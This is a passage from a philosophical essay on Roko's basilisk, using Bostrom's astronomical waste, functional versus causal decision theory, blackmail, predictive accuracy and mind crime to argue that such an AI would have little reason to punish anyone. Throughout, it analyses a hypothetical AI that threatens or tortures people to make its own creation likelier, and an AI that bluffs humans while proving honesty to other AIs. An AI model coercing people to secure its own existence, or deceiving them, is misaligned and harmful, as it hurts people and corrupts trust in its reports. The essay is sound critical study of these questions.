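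This looks like a very strong motive for haste, and the accuracy objection does not affect it. Bostrom argues, however, that a utilitarian who cares about possible lives should worry much less about delay than about the risk of never reaching the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, the expected loss from a one per cent chance of losing it is the same as the loss from a delay of ten million years. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

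By the same reckoning, ten years of delay matter as much as a one in 100 million chance of losing everything. Both put an enormous number of lives at stake, but the chance of failure matters far more than the date. An AI that reasoned this way would accept arriving ten years late if the delay made its arrival even slightly more certain.

Many people don't think that failing to create someone is a loss to anybody. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist, so someone who holds this view can ignore the 10³⁷. In 2003 Bostrom thought that such a person should still care about speed, because people already alive would benefit from the new technology only if they survived until it came.

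In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works through this case for speed. In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice is between launching it immediately and never launching it, launching gives them a longer life on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. When waiting can make the launch safer, he weighs the added safety against the deaths in the meantime. He deliberately leaves out simulation and conscious digital minds, so in his model anyone who dies before the launch cannot be restored.

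Whether the AI can restore the dead affects whether people should hurry to launch it. Suppose that launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 8 per cent, and that 7 per cent of people now alive (about 548 million of 8 billion) would die during the wait. Counting only the years after the launch, an average person who launches now can expect 90 per cent of 1,400 years, or 1,260. If death is permanent, waiting gives her 93 per cent of 92 per cent of 1,400, or about 1,198. Adding the ten years or so that she might live while waiting doesn't make up the difference, so she should hurry. But if the AI can restore people who died during the wait, waiting gives her 92 per cent of 1,400, or 1,288. She should then wait, because dying before the launch would no longer deprive her of those years, while a failed launch still would.

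Being able to restore the dead removes most of the reason to build the AI quickly on a person-affecting view. Much of that reason remains if possible lives count too, but even a tiny change in the chance of success matters more than speed.

### An AI that nobody builds

If a war kills everyone in 2055, no Friendly AI arrives in 2060 to restore the dead. They also stay dead if an AI that doesn't care about people takes control first, because it would have no wish to reconstruct them even if it could.

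Roko's own argument depends on this loss. LessWrong's wiki article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, emphasizes speed as RationalWiki does, but in the passage it quotes, Roko wrote that the threat would "increase the chances of a positive singularity" and didn't mention an earlier date.

The accuracy objection therefore works against the retelling but not against the original. An AI that can undo the deaths of the 2050s has much less reason to wish it had been built in 2050, but just as much reason to wish its creation had been likely. Whether frightening donors could have made its creation any likelier is a separate question that restoring the dead doesn't answer.

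If the dead can be restored, Roko's motive even becomes stronger. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who hold a person-affecting view could in principle care about the dead, but that our actions probably have little or no effect on how well past people's lives went. That is reasonable if death is permanent. But if a future AI could bring the dead back, a disaster that prevented anyone from building it would take away the second lives of perhaps 100 billion people, as well as ending the lives of the 8 billion now alive. The accuracy objection is meant to show that the AI needn't worry about deaths, but an AI that can restore the dead has more than ten times as many people to worry about failing.

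The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted in the same way. Bostrom coined the term for the loss from delay, but writers now usually use it for the loss from never expanding into space, as the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* notes.

| Loss | How large is it? | Does restoration repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during a ten-year delay | About 548 million people | Yes. They live again, on average five years after they died. |
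| Suffering during the delay | Nobody has a good estimate | Partly. The AI can compensate people, but they still suffered. |
| Lives that never began because of the delay | 10²² to 10³⁷ on Bostrom's figures, and none on a person-affecting view | No. There is nobody to restore. |
| The chance that nobody builds a Friendly AI | The whole future, including every second life | No. An AI that doesn't exist restores nobody. |

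Delay can still matter to Roko's AI if the world is dangerous before the AI is built. Suppose each year carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would permanently rule out a good future. Over ten years, the risk is about one percentage point, which Bostrom would count as being as bad as more than ten million years of delay. An AI that cared only about how likely it was to be created would want people to get through such a period quickly.

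But hurrying can make failure more likely, if the builders skip safety work and produce an AI that doesn't share human values. In that case, a benevolent AI would have wanted them to slow down, and frightening them into working faster would have made a good outcome less likely. Roko avoided this difficulty by aiming the threat at people who gave too little to reducing existential risk, whether or not their money would have brought the AI sooner.

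## Once the AI exists, what could punishment achieve?

The AI has good reason to wish that its creation had been more likely, even if it can restore the dead. But by the time it can punish anyone, it already exists. Suppose it arrives in 2060, and that in 2045 a man who knew all about it spent his savings on a boat. Nothing the AI does to him can redirect that money to the people who were trying to build it.

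A causal decision theorist would therefore conclude that the AI has no reason to punish the man. Punishing him would gain the AI nothing and take computing power that it could use for something else, and a benevolent AI would also count his pain as a loss. LessWrong commenters made this objection to Roko's argument at the time.

Courts also punish people for past acts, often for good reasons. Jailing a burglar may deter other burglars, and it prevents him from breaking into more homes while he is in jail. But people build the first superintelligence only once, so the AI has no later donors to deter from withholding money, and someone who bought a boat instead of donating isn't a danger to anyone.

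A causal AI might still want a reputation for carrying out its threats. It could rewrite its own code so that it always carried them out, and other agents who read the code would then believe its threats. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that this gives it no reason to punish anyone for what happened in 2045. Rewriting the code can only affect predictions made afterwards, so an AI that did this in 2060 would care only about threats from 2060 onwards. To threaten the man with the boat, it would have to reason differently from the start.

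### Alice, Bob and the transparent boxes

Under policy-based decision theories, punishment might still have a purpose once the AI exists. When Alice reads Bob's code and works out what he will do, she is in effect running part of his program in her head. Two calculators that multiply 17 by 23 both show 391, although neither affects the other. In the same way, Bob's program gives the same answer in Alice's head as it will when a machine runs it. Bob therefore can't seem ruthless to Alice and then relent once he sees that punishing her is pointless.

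*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes an agent that takes such links into account. The agent asks which output of its decision function, rather than which physical act, would lead to the best outcome. Soares and Yudkowsky developed this approach, called functional decision theory.

Unlike the player in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, Bob can see whether Alice left the money when he runs. A closer comparison is a version with transparent boxes, where the player can see whether the $1 million is there before choosing. If it is, a causal agent takes both boxes, while a functional agent takes only the one with the million and leaves the other $1,000. The functional agent reasons that if it were the kind of agent that took both, it would almost certainly have found the large box empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent whose rule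 is to leave the $1,000 earns about $990,000 on average, and one whose rule is to take it earns about $11,000.

In this comparison, the AI is the player and the donors are Omega, because the donors make a prediction and then decide whether to provide the prize. The AI in 2060 can see that it exists, just as the player can see the million. To punish the man with the boat, it would have to act as though its existence were still at stake.

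The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses a similar case to argue against the theory. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he is very glad to exist, and he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born. The theory therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable, for the sake of a birth that has already happened. It would be just as strange for an AI that already exists to torture people so that its creation would have been likely.

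Schwarz also asks how such an agent is supposed to do the calculation. It has to work out what would have happened if its decision function had given a different output. That means supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no general method for this and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. So even an AI that follows functional decision theory has no agreed way to work out how much a punishment policy helped it to exist.

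### What a punishment policy is worth

Suppose the AI could work this out. The value of the policy would then be

V = Δp·B − n·c

where Δp is the change in the AI's chance of existing that results from the policy, B is the value of its existence, n is the number of people it punishes, and c is the harm to each of them. Since the AI only punishes anyone if it exists, the cost should strictly be multiplied by the chance that it does. Leaving this out makes the policy look somewhat worse than it is, but doesn't affect the argument.

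Let one unit be the value of a good human life. Suppose the AI punishes 1,000 people and counts the harm to each as equal to the loss of a million good lives. The total harm is then a billion units. If B is 8 billion, or one good life for each person now alive, the policy has to raise the AI's chance of existing by 12.5 percentage points for the expected benefit to equal the harm. A rise of 0.01 percentage points would be worth only 800,000 units.

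If B is 10³⁸, the number of lives Bostrom thought a settled supercluster could support at once, the policy breaks even when Δp is 10⁻²⁹. A Δp of one in 10,000 would be worth 10³⁴ lives. Even if the AI punished a billion people instead of 1,000, the harm would barely change the result.

| Change in the AI's chance of existing (Δp) | V if B is 8 billion | V if B is 10³⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 1 in 10,000 | About −1 billion | About +10³⁴ |
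| None | −1 billion | −1 billion |
| Down by 1 in 10,000 | About −1 billion | About −10³⁴ |

An enormous future can't justify the policy unless the policy makes that future more likely, so when B is astronomical, the argument depends on whether Δp is positive. If Δp is zero, the AI has tortured 1,000 people for nothing, however large B is. If Δp is even slightly negative, a large B makes the policy a disaster.

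The formula leaves out the fear the threat causes among people alive now, including those who give as much as they can. It also assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of torture, which many moral theories deny.

### Could a donor know what the AI would do?

Δp is positive only if people give more because the AI really would punish them, and would be less inclined to give if it wouldn't. It isn't enough that they are afraid and give more.

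Suppose that donors who were certain of punishment would give enough to raise the AI's chance of existing by one percentage point, and that donors who were less certain would give proportionately less. Let *h* be the probability they assign to punishment if the AI really would punish them, and *f* the probability they assign if it wouldn't. Then

Δp = 0.01 × (*h* − *f*)

Alice can read Bob's code, so for her *h* is 1 and *f* is 0. If all donors were like Alice, the AI would get the whole percentage point. But someone who has only read about the basilisk on a blog might put the chance of punishment at 5 per cent whatever the AI is really like. Then *h* and *f* are both 0.05, and Δp is zero. This reader's fear does help the AI, but it would have helped just as much if the AI were never going to punish anybody.

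Yudkowsky made this objection in both his replies to the basilisk. In 2010 he told Roko that a distant superintelligence has a motive to carry out blackmail only against people who think about it in sufficient detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about it that way would know enough to succeed. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be.

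Policy-based agents cooperate with their own copies in the prisoner's dilemma, but Soares argues that this does not make them cooperative in general. Such an agent would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" on it, because the rock will do the same thing either way. Donors who respond to an essay about a possible AI, and not to the AI itself, are like the rock. A policy-based AI would benefit from their money but would have no reason to use resources to punish those who kept theirs.

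One LessWrong user has argued more recently that such threats may work on people after all, though the AI in this version need not be benevolent and may simply want to exist. The user argues that most of a superintelligence's mind has nothing to do with whether it will punish anyone, so people only need to understand the argument for punishment, which is simple enough for a human to follow. In an earlier discussion, the same user compared this to chess, where someone who can't predict a strong program's moves can still predict that it will usually value a queen more than a pawn.

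The chess comparison supports some predictions about a superintelligence, such as that it would probably prefer to exist. But whether it would punish people depends on whether punishment helps it to exist, which depends on how well people can predict it. The decision also depends on everything else the AI knows and cares about, any of which might give it a reason not to punish. The user accepts that if an AI could think through the argument for punishment and then discard it, a person who found the argument convincing would have been mistaken about the AI. To rule out the AI discarding the argument, a person would have to know a great deal about the rest of its mind.

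But when B is 10³⁸, the AI needs only a tiny link between its policy and people's choices. With the one-percentage-point figure, *h* must exceed *f* by only 10⁻²⁷, and it is hard to be sure that any two quantities are that close. In a similar problem that Soares discusses, people hope that an AI will reward them for releasing it. He thinks a superintelligence could become confident, to within one part in 10²⁴, that their decision to release it had not depended on what it would actually do. That takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses, and the AI could get much of it by examining what they had looked at and how they had reasoned.

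Nobody can check a claim like that today, and people disagree widely about how likely the threat is. In the LessWrong discussion, the worried user thought that responding to the basilisk would change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000, while a commenter put the chance of being revived and tortured nearer one in 10 billion. The policy could also have a minute effect in the opposite direction. If a few people would give less to a project because its AI might torture them, *h* − *f* no longer measures how much the policy helps, and Δp may be slightly below zero. Because B is so large, even a slightly negative Δp would make the policy a terrible mistake.

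### The advantage of bluffing

The AI would benefit if people believed the threat, but carrying it out would leave it worse off. It therefore does best if people believe the threat and it then punishes nobody. That outcome would be worth Δp·B instead of Δp·B − n·c, and 1,000 people would not be tortured. A benevolent AI would also prefer this because it doesn't want to hurt them.

In 2014 Yudkowsky compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would most like to defect secretly while the other cooperates. For the blackmailing AI, defecting means letting people believe the threat and then not torturing anyone. People can count on the AI to "cooperate" by torturing them only if they know it well enough to rule out a bluff. Two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other might manage this, but Yudkowsky asked why a human would go to so much trouble, even if it were possible,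 to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

Alice might make a mistake even if she can read Bob's code. Suppose the code is ten million lines long, and one obscure line cancels the punishment as soon as Bob confirms that the past can't change. If Alice misses that line, she gives in to the threat, and Bob never has to punish anybody. Soares notes that parts of a mind can be too opaque for a human to follow but perfectly clear to another superintelligence. An AI like this could bluff people while still proving its honesty to other superintelligences.

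The worried LessWrong user suggests that the AI could reduce the loss of life by punishing people in only a small, random share of possible universes. If it punished them in one universe in 1,000, the average loss would fall from a billion lives to a million. But donors who can't tell whether the AI punishes people in every universe or in one in 1,000 probably can't tell whether it punishes them in none, so the AI could save the remaining million lives by punishing no one.

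Yudkowsky was reluctant to explain all this in case someone found a way around the problem, and he said he was withholding other obstacles. People who were already anxious couldn't judge these undisclosed objections. But the argument about bluffing doesn't depend on them. Bluffing is impossible only if people can tell what the AI will really do, and nobody has yet shown how they could.

### What if people refuse?

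Even if people could read the AI's code, they might refuse to give in. Suppose that Alice never pays blackmailers. Bob can't get any money by punishing her, so a policy of doing so would only leave him worse off. In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky thought it was obviously sensible for people to take part in acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He also suggested that a Friendly AI would probably protect people from such blackmail by cancelling out the effects of anything they did because of a real threat, so that no superintelligence could gain by making one.

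Yudkowsky and Soares use an example to explain why refusing can be worthwhile. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000, and once the program is running, only his payment can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. A causal agent who receives her letter pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. A functional agent refuses, and since the blackmailer can predict this, she normally doesn't blackmail it.

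If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, the better choice depends on how often. Suppose she wrongly starts the program against 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 cost of paying. At 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and a functional agent would pay. So the theory recommends refusing only when blackmailers are sufficiently unlikely to carry out threats against people who refuse.

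This leaves a gap in the defence, because a blackmailer might commit itself to punishing everyone who refuses, even if it knows that the punishment will never persuade anybody. Soares strongly suspects that a functional agent would still refuse, because giving in would invite exploitation by everyone else it might meet. He adds that a threat fails if it is made in the hope that it might work. To influence such an agent, the blackmailer would have to be willing to carry out the threat even knowing that this would achieve nothing. It would be odd to expect this of an AI that punishes people to achieve something, and odder still of one that cares about them.

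Refusal also doesn't have to be total. Yudkowsky gives the example of two players who must agree on how to divide $10. One thinks $5 each is fair, but the other insists on $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky would have the first player accept slightly less than five times in six. The second player would then receive slightly less than $5 on average (five-sixths of $6 is $5) and so would gain nothing by making the demand.

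None of this is a proof. In 2010 Yudkowsky said that a formal argument would have to wait for a better version of his theory. Nobody has since proved that policy-based agents resist blackmail in general, or that they would give in to it. Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition of a blackmail-free outcome either.

People aren't perfectly consistent agents either. Some find the basilisk frightening and might act on their fear, but many others refuse. The worried user takes their anxiety as evidence that the threat could work, and fears it may be too late for anyone who has already thought about it in depth to commit to refusing. But agents that follow functional decision theory don't need to commit in advance. They refuse even after the blackmail letter arrives, because the blackmailer responds to the choice it predicts they will make, not to when they made it. Several people who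 answered the user similarly said that nobody has a reason to threaten someone who won't act on the threat.

### Is it rational to refuse blackmail?

Schwarz thinks refusing to pay a blackmailer can be absurd. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but has made a mistake about you, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

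Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. They meet fewer blackmailers than causal agents do, but they do much worse once they meet one, so which kind of agent does better depends on what one counts. A proud and vengeful causal agent, who would rather bring down a blackmailer than pay, will deter blackmailers just as well as a functional agent. Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their case from premises that both sides accept.

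William MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, also argues that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is roughly that an agent who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the best one. He thinks the theory is deeply indeterminate too, partly because there is no clear fact about when two systems are running the same algorithm. That is a serious problem for the basilisk, since it isn't clear that a person who vaguely imagines a superintelligence is running any part of its program. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory*, reports that nearly all philosophers who sympathise with the movement around LessWrong still complain about its mistakes, especially in decision theory.

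These criticisms apply to the AI as well as to the people it might blackmail. In 2060 the AI knows that torturing the man with the boat would cause a great deal of pain and raise no money, so if MacAskill is right, it should leave him alone. The criticisms also suggest that people should give in to blackmail, which might seem to support the basilisk argument, but anyone who knows that the AI reasons this way has no threat to give in to.

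| | People give in to threats they believe | People refuse all threats |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses the act with the best effects | It has no reason to punish anyone | It has no reason to punish anyone |
| The AI chooses the policy with the best results | Punishment might pay if people can tell what the AI will do | Punishment gains nothing |

The basilisk therefore works only if the AI follows one kind of decision theory and people behave as that theory's critics recommend. This combination is possible, since people don't usually follow any decision theory closely. But it is only one of four, and even then the threat fails if the AI can bluff.

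An AI that wanted revenge for its own sake, like Schwarz's vengeful agent, would punish people whatever decision theory it followed. But it would not be punishing them to make its own existence more likely, and anyone who proposes this would have to explain how a benevolent AI came to want revenge.

### Would fear help a Friendly AI?

Suppose, finally, that people can read the AI's code, believe it will torture them, and don't refuse on principle. Roko's argument assumes they would respond by giving more money, but they might instead join a mob trying to stop the AI.

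The people threatened by Roko's AI could also build a different one. Yudkowsky has said he would have done this if he had ever expected a particular design to torture people for failing to help. Many of those threatened are unusually able to do it because they are funding or designing the AI. Someone who can read Bob's code well enough to find the punishment policy may also be able to delete it.

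A benevolent AI wants the good future to happen and has no special reason to care which AI brings it about. Unlike a selfish AI, it wouldn't count its replacement as a loss if people built an equally good AI that didn't torture anybody. For a benevolent AI, B is the value of having a Friendly AI at all, and Δp is the change in the chance that people build one. If the threat leads people to build a Friendly AI that doesn't punish instead of one that does, they get the same good future without the torture.

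The threat could easily make that future less likely. Suppose extra donations raise the chance of a Friendly AI by one in 100,000, but the prospect of torture drives away researchers and supporters and lowers that chance by one in 10,000. Δp is then minus nine in 100,000. These numbers are illustrative, but nobody has evidence that the effect on donations would be larger.

Frightened people also have to guess which AI to help. One person who answered the worried user imagined two possible AIs that hate each other, each of which would torture anyone who helped the other. The user replied that the original basilisk stands out as the one to obey, because most people who think about such threats have heard of it. But the basilisk's internet fame hardly affects which AI people eventually build.

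The user's advice shows how badly the threat might backfire. The user argues that someone who took the basilisk seriously would choose to speed up AI progress, and that an alignment researcher, whose job is to make AI share human values, might consider resigning. That could suit an AI that only wanted to exist, but it would make a Friendly AI less likely. If people respond to fear like this, a benevolent AI would want them not to fear it.

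## Would an AI that predicts people accurately find anyone to punish?

Roko's AI spares people who have never thought about existential risk. That makes sense if it punishes only to influence people, because a threat can't influence anyone who hasn't heard of it. But a threat also fails to influence someone who hears of it and ignores it, like the man who knew about the AI and bought the boat anyway. If the AI spares ignorant people because threatening them would achieve nothing, it has the same reason to spare him.

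The accuracy objection is about what the AI could copy, but accuracy also counts against punishment because of what the AI could predict. An AI that knew exactly how each person would respond to a threat would threaten only those who would give in. They would all help, so it would never have to carry out the threat. It would never have threatened the people who would refuse, so it would have nobody to punish.

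According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko expected the AI to target people who had thought about his argument, because they had a better chance of simulating the AI's code in their heads. But some of those who thought hardest about it, including Yudkowsky, decided to ignore the threat.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out that if the AI accurately simulated a woman who ignores all acausal blackmail, it would see that threatening her is pointless. A less accurate AI might threaten her because it wrongly expected her to give in, then punish her when she refused. How many people it punished would depend on how often it made such mistakes.

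### How accurate would the AI have to be?

Suppose that 100,000 people know Roko's argument. One per cent of them would help the AI if it threatened them, and none would help otherwise. Suppose that punishing one person does ten times as much harm as one extra helper does good. These numbers are invented, but they show how the result depends on the accuracy of the AI's predictions.

If the AI threatens everyone, it gains 1,000 helpers but has to punish 99,000 people. Punishing them does as much harm as losing 990,000 helpers, so the AI ends up worse off by the equivalent of 989,000 helpers.

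Now suppose the AI predicts how each person would respond and threatens only those it expects to help. If it is right about 99 per cent of people in each group, it threatens 990 of the 1,000 who would help. It also threatens 1 per cent of the 99,000 who wouldn't, which is another 990 people, so half the people it threatens refuse. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that even a good test gives many false alarms.

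| Whom the AI threatens | Extra helpers | People punished | Net gain, counted in helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 99,000 | −989,000 |
| Those it expects to help, with 99% accuracy | 990 | 990 | −8,910 |
| Those it expects to help, with 99.99% accuracy | About 1,000 | About 10 | About +901 |
| Those it expects to help, with 100% accuracy | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |

If the AI's accuracy is *a*, it breaks even when

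1,000 × *a* = 10 × 99,000 × (1 − *a*)

which gives an accuracy of about 99.9 per cent. At that point it punishes about 100 people. A less accurate AI would do better to threaten nobody. A more accurate one gains from making threats, but it punishes fewer and fewer people as its accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

Whether an AI should threaten everyone depends heavily on the ten-to-one ratio. If one extra helper did as much good as 1,000 punishments did harm, which is conceivable on Bostrom's figures for the size of the future, threatening all 100,000 people would be worthwhile. But a perfect predictor could get the same 1,000 helpers without punishing the other 99,000 people, so it would do better to leave those people alone, however much a helper is worth.

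Some people might respond to the threat without doing everything the AI wanted. Suppose a donor would give $10,000 under threat but never $50,000. If the AI demanded $50,000 from everybody, it would have to punish him even though the threat had worked. A perfect predictor would demand $10,000 from him and get it.

Human choices might also be partly random, so that even complete knowledge of a person gives only the odds of what he will do. Suppose someone has a 60 per cent chance of helping if threatened and would never help otherwise. Threatening him gains 0.6 of a helper on average, but there is a 40 per cent chance of having to punish him, and the expected harm from that equals the loss of four helpers. With these numbers, the AI should threaten only people who are at least 91 per cent likely to help if threatened. It might then punish a few of them, but no more than about one in 11 on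 average.

All the gains in the table assume that people respond to what the AI would really do. If they can't tell what it would do, its policy produces no extra helpers, and the gain is zero however accurately the AI predicts people. Threatening only selected people makes the policy harder to predict, because a donor has to predict the AI's prediction of him as well as its rule for punishing people who refuse.

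### What if people make themselves immune?

A donor might reason that keeping his money will show that threats don't move him, so the AI will exempt him from punishment. If all 1,000 potential helpers reason this way, the AI gets nothing. It may therefore have to threaten a whole class of people and punish everyone in it who refuses, including those it knows no threat could have moved.

Legal philosophers have had a similar argument about excuses. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, notes that advanced legal systems generally excuse people who were, for example, unconscious or mistaken about the physical consequences of their movements. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had defended excuses because threats can't deter such people. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019), Hart replied that this shows only that threatening them is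 pointless, and punishing them might still deter others. For example, a court that never accepted insanity pleas would jail some insane people, but no sane burglar could hope to escape jail by faking madness. Similarly, the AI might punish the man with the boat because of the effect on his neighbour.

In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the worried LessWrong user makes the related claim that a selfish AI's threat has to apply to everyone able to consider it, and that people are therefore unlikely to escape it by declaring themselves exceptions.

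A burglar can benefit from faking madness because a jury can't see into his mind. But a perfect predictor would know whether a donor was really unmoved by a threat or only pretending to be. It would have to use its predictions to decide whom to threaten, and then stick to that decision, because the threat would be empty if it spared people for refusing. A donor who would give in gains nothing by telling himself that he wouldn't.

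The AI does lose the help of people who really become unmoved by its threats. It could threaten to punish anyone who makes himself immune, but RationalWiki's article points out that someone whose strategy is to ignore acausal blackmail will also ignore an attempt to blackmail him out of that strategy. The AI would again have to predict who would give in to this second threat.

Threatening a whole class could still be worthwhile if most people would obey a rule without exceptions but would use any exception to avoid obeying. Suppose that 95 per cent of the 100,000 would help under such a rule, and that nobody would help if the AI exempted people it couldn't persuade. The strict rule produces 95,000 helpers and 5,000 punishments, for a net gain of 45,000. Even a perfect predictor would then have a reason to punish 5,000 people it knew the threat would never persuade.

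With the ten-to-one ratio, this works only if at least 91 per cent of the class would give in. Roko's argument seems to have persuaded a far smaller share of people. Most respondents to the 2016 survey had never felt anxious about it, and feeling anxious falls far short of giving away all one's spare income. The AI could choose a narrower class, such as people who had lost sleep over the idea, but the better the class matched those who would give in, the fewer people the AI would have to punish.

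The share of people who must give in for the threat to be worthwhile falls if each helper is worth more. If one helper outweighed 1,000 punishments, threatening the whole class would be worthwhile even if only 1 per cent gave in. So the argument that a perfect predictor would have nobody to punish works only if exempting people whom threats can't sway doesn't make others harder to sway.

### Would predicting people create victims?

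To predict how a woman would respond to a threat, the AI needs a model of her. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that if an AI tries to model the people around it as accurately as possible, some of its models may themselves be people. He compares this to the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with circles upon circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers' best model was a simplified copy of the solar system. They used it to calculate where each planet would be from moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

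The best model of a person may likewise be a simulation of her mind. If someone asked Yudkowsky whether he was conscious, he would say he seemed to be. An accurate model of him would have to give the same answer, perhaps for much the same reason. He thinks the model might be a person, though not the same person as him.

Greene (2018) makes a similar argument in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. He says most philosophers of mind accept that a mind could run on something other than a brain if the computation were similar enough. He argues that simulated people would need nearly the same mental processes as real people to behave just as they do, so they would probably be conscious too.

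But predicting one choice may take much less than simulating a whole person. A woman who has been married for 40 years may know that her husband would refuse to lend his brother money, even though she can't simulate his brain. The AI only needs to predict whether a donor would give money if threatened, not everything he would say about consciousness. However, in the example it has to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, which is probably more accurate than most people could be about strangers.

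To the suggestion that a model containing abstractions and uncertainties wouldn't be conscious, Yudkowsky replies that this would be very convenient, but nobody knows that it's true. An AI might also test many versions of a person before finding one that fits the evidence, and deleting the rejected versions might kill people. If it tried 1,000 versions of each of the 100,000 people in the example, it could create and destroy 100 million minds to gain 1,000 helpers.

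In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, defines it as an AI containing morally relevant computations and treating them badly. In the main example, an AI simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. The summary lists blackmail as another reason an AI might simulate such beings. Bostrom was describing ways an AI project could go terribly wrong, so he wasn't suggesting that a benevolent AI would do this.

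Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply a test, which he called a nonperson predicate, before running a model. The test must return 1 for every person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else. If it returns 0, the model is definitely not a person and the AI can safely run it, but if it returns 1, the model may be a person. A test that always returned 1 would never endanger anybody, but it would also prevent the AI from running any models. A useful test has to return 0 for most of the models the AI needs, including some good models of people.

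Yudkowsky admitted that he had no useful test. When a reader asked why the AI couldn't work one out for itself, he replied that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Another reader suggested that the AI might reason abstractly about what a model would do instead of running it, but readers also recognised that this reasoning would itself have to pass the test.

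Recent work hasn't settled which computations would be conscious. Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), proposes that a person must have agency, self-awareness and the ability to understand other minds, and finds the evidence on whether current AI systems meet these conditions inconclusive. Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime*, discussed in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is about the possible suffering of digital minds, including digitally mapped human brains. Ward's evidence comes from systems such as language models, so it can't show whether a detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. But language models can already predict some of what people write without simulating anyone's brain. If they aren't conscious, predicting people doesn't always require a conscious model.

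If the AI can predict people without creating conscious minds, its predictions don't give it anyone to torture. It can work out that the man would buy a boat without any simulated man feeling anything. To torture a copy of him, it would also have to make one that could suffer. Chalmers describes an intelligence agency that simulates people under torture to study their reactions. He says one natural view is that this would be horrific if the simulated people were conscious and might be acceptable if they weren't. An AI with an accurate unconscious model could learn everything the agency wanted to know without hurting anybody.

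If accurate prediction requires conscious minds, a benevolent AI has a reason not to make such predictions. To find out who would give in, it might have to make conscious people fear torture, including the 99,000 it would decide not to threaten. It could avoid this by using cruder models, but it would make more mistakes. If its accuracy fell from 99.99 per cent to 99 per cent, it would punish 990 people instead of ten, and threatening anyone would no longer be worthwhile.

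A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* was less troubled by mind crime. The commenter thought that if an AI committed it only until it was mature enough to see that such acts conflicted with its values, the harm would be large but the benefits would far outweigh it. This argument might excuse an immature AI's mistakes, but it gives a superintelligence that already understands the harm no reason to create more minds to threaten or punish.

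### The suggestion that one may be the copy

If the AI can make conscious copies of people, a person may wonder whether he is one of them. He can't tell from remembering an ordinary childhood, because an accurate copy would remember it too. RationalWiki's article traces this idea to a February 2010 post by Armstrong and says Roko didn't use it.

The idea resembles Bostrom's simulation argument. As Greene explains it, if our civilisation is likely to run many simulations of its own past, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we probably are too. Bostrom doesn't draw that conclusion, because civilisations may nearly always die out first or have no interest in running such simulations. He suggests dividing our confidence among the three possibilities, which gives about a one in three chance that we are simulated. The argument doesn't involve punishment, since people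 might run simulations for history or entertainment.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, tries to connect the two ideas. In the ordinary world, perhaps one person in 10,000 has wondered whether to help bring about an AI like Roko's. If somebody had filled the universe with simulated people wondering about this, nearly everyone would be wondering about it. Someone who wonders about it therefore seems to have evidence favouring the simulation by 10,000 to one.

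But even strong evidence can leave an extremely unlikely idea unlikely. If the odds of the simulation were one in a billion beforehand, they would be about one in 100,000 afterwards. The evidence also supports other simulations equally well, including one whose creators reward everybody who ignores the threat. The post's author accepts that the reasoning applies to any world full of people with the same thoughts, but later doubts that it works at all, because each hypothesis contains exactly one person with the author's own experiences.

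The suggestion does change the part of Roko's argument that depends on personal identity. A donor who believes that copies are never the original person can ignore what happens to copies of him after his death. But if he may already be a copy, the AI could hurt him directly, whether or not he is the same person as anyone who lived before.

It doesn't give the AI a better motive, though. A simulated donor has only simulated money, which can't help create an AI that already exists. The AI benefits only if the original donor gave more because he couldn't tell whether he was the original or a copy, and even then the AI could bluff and make no copies.

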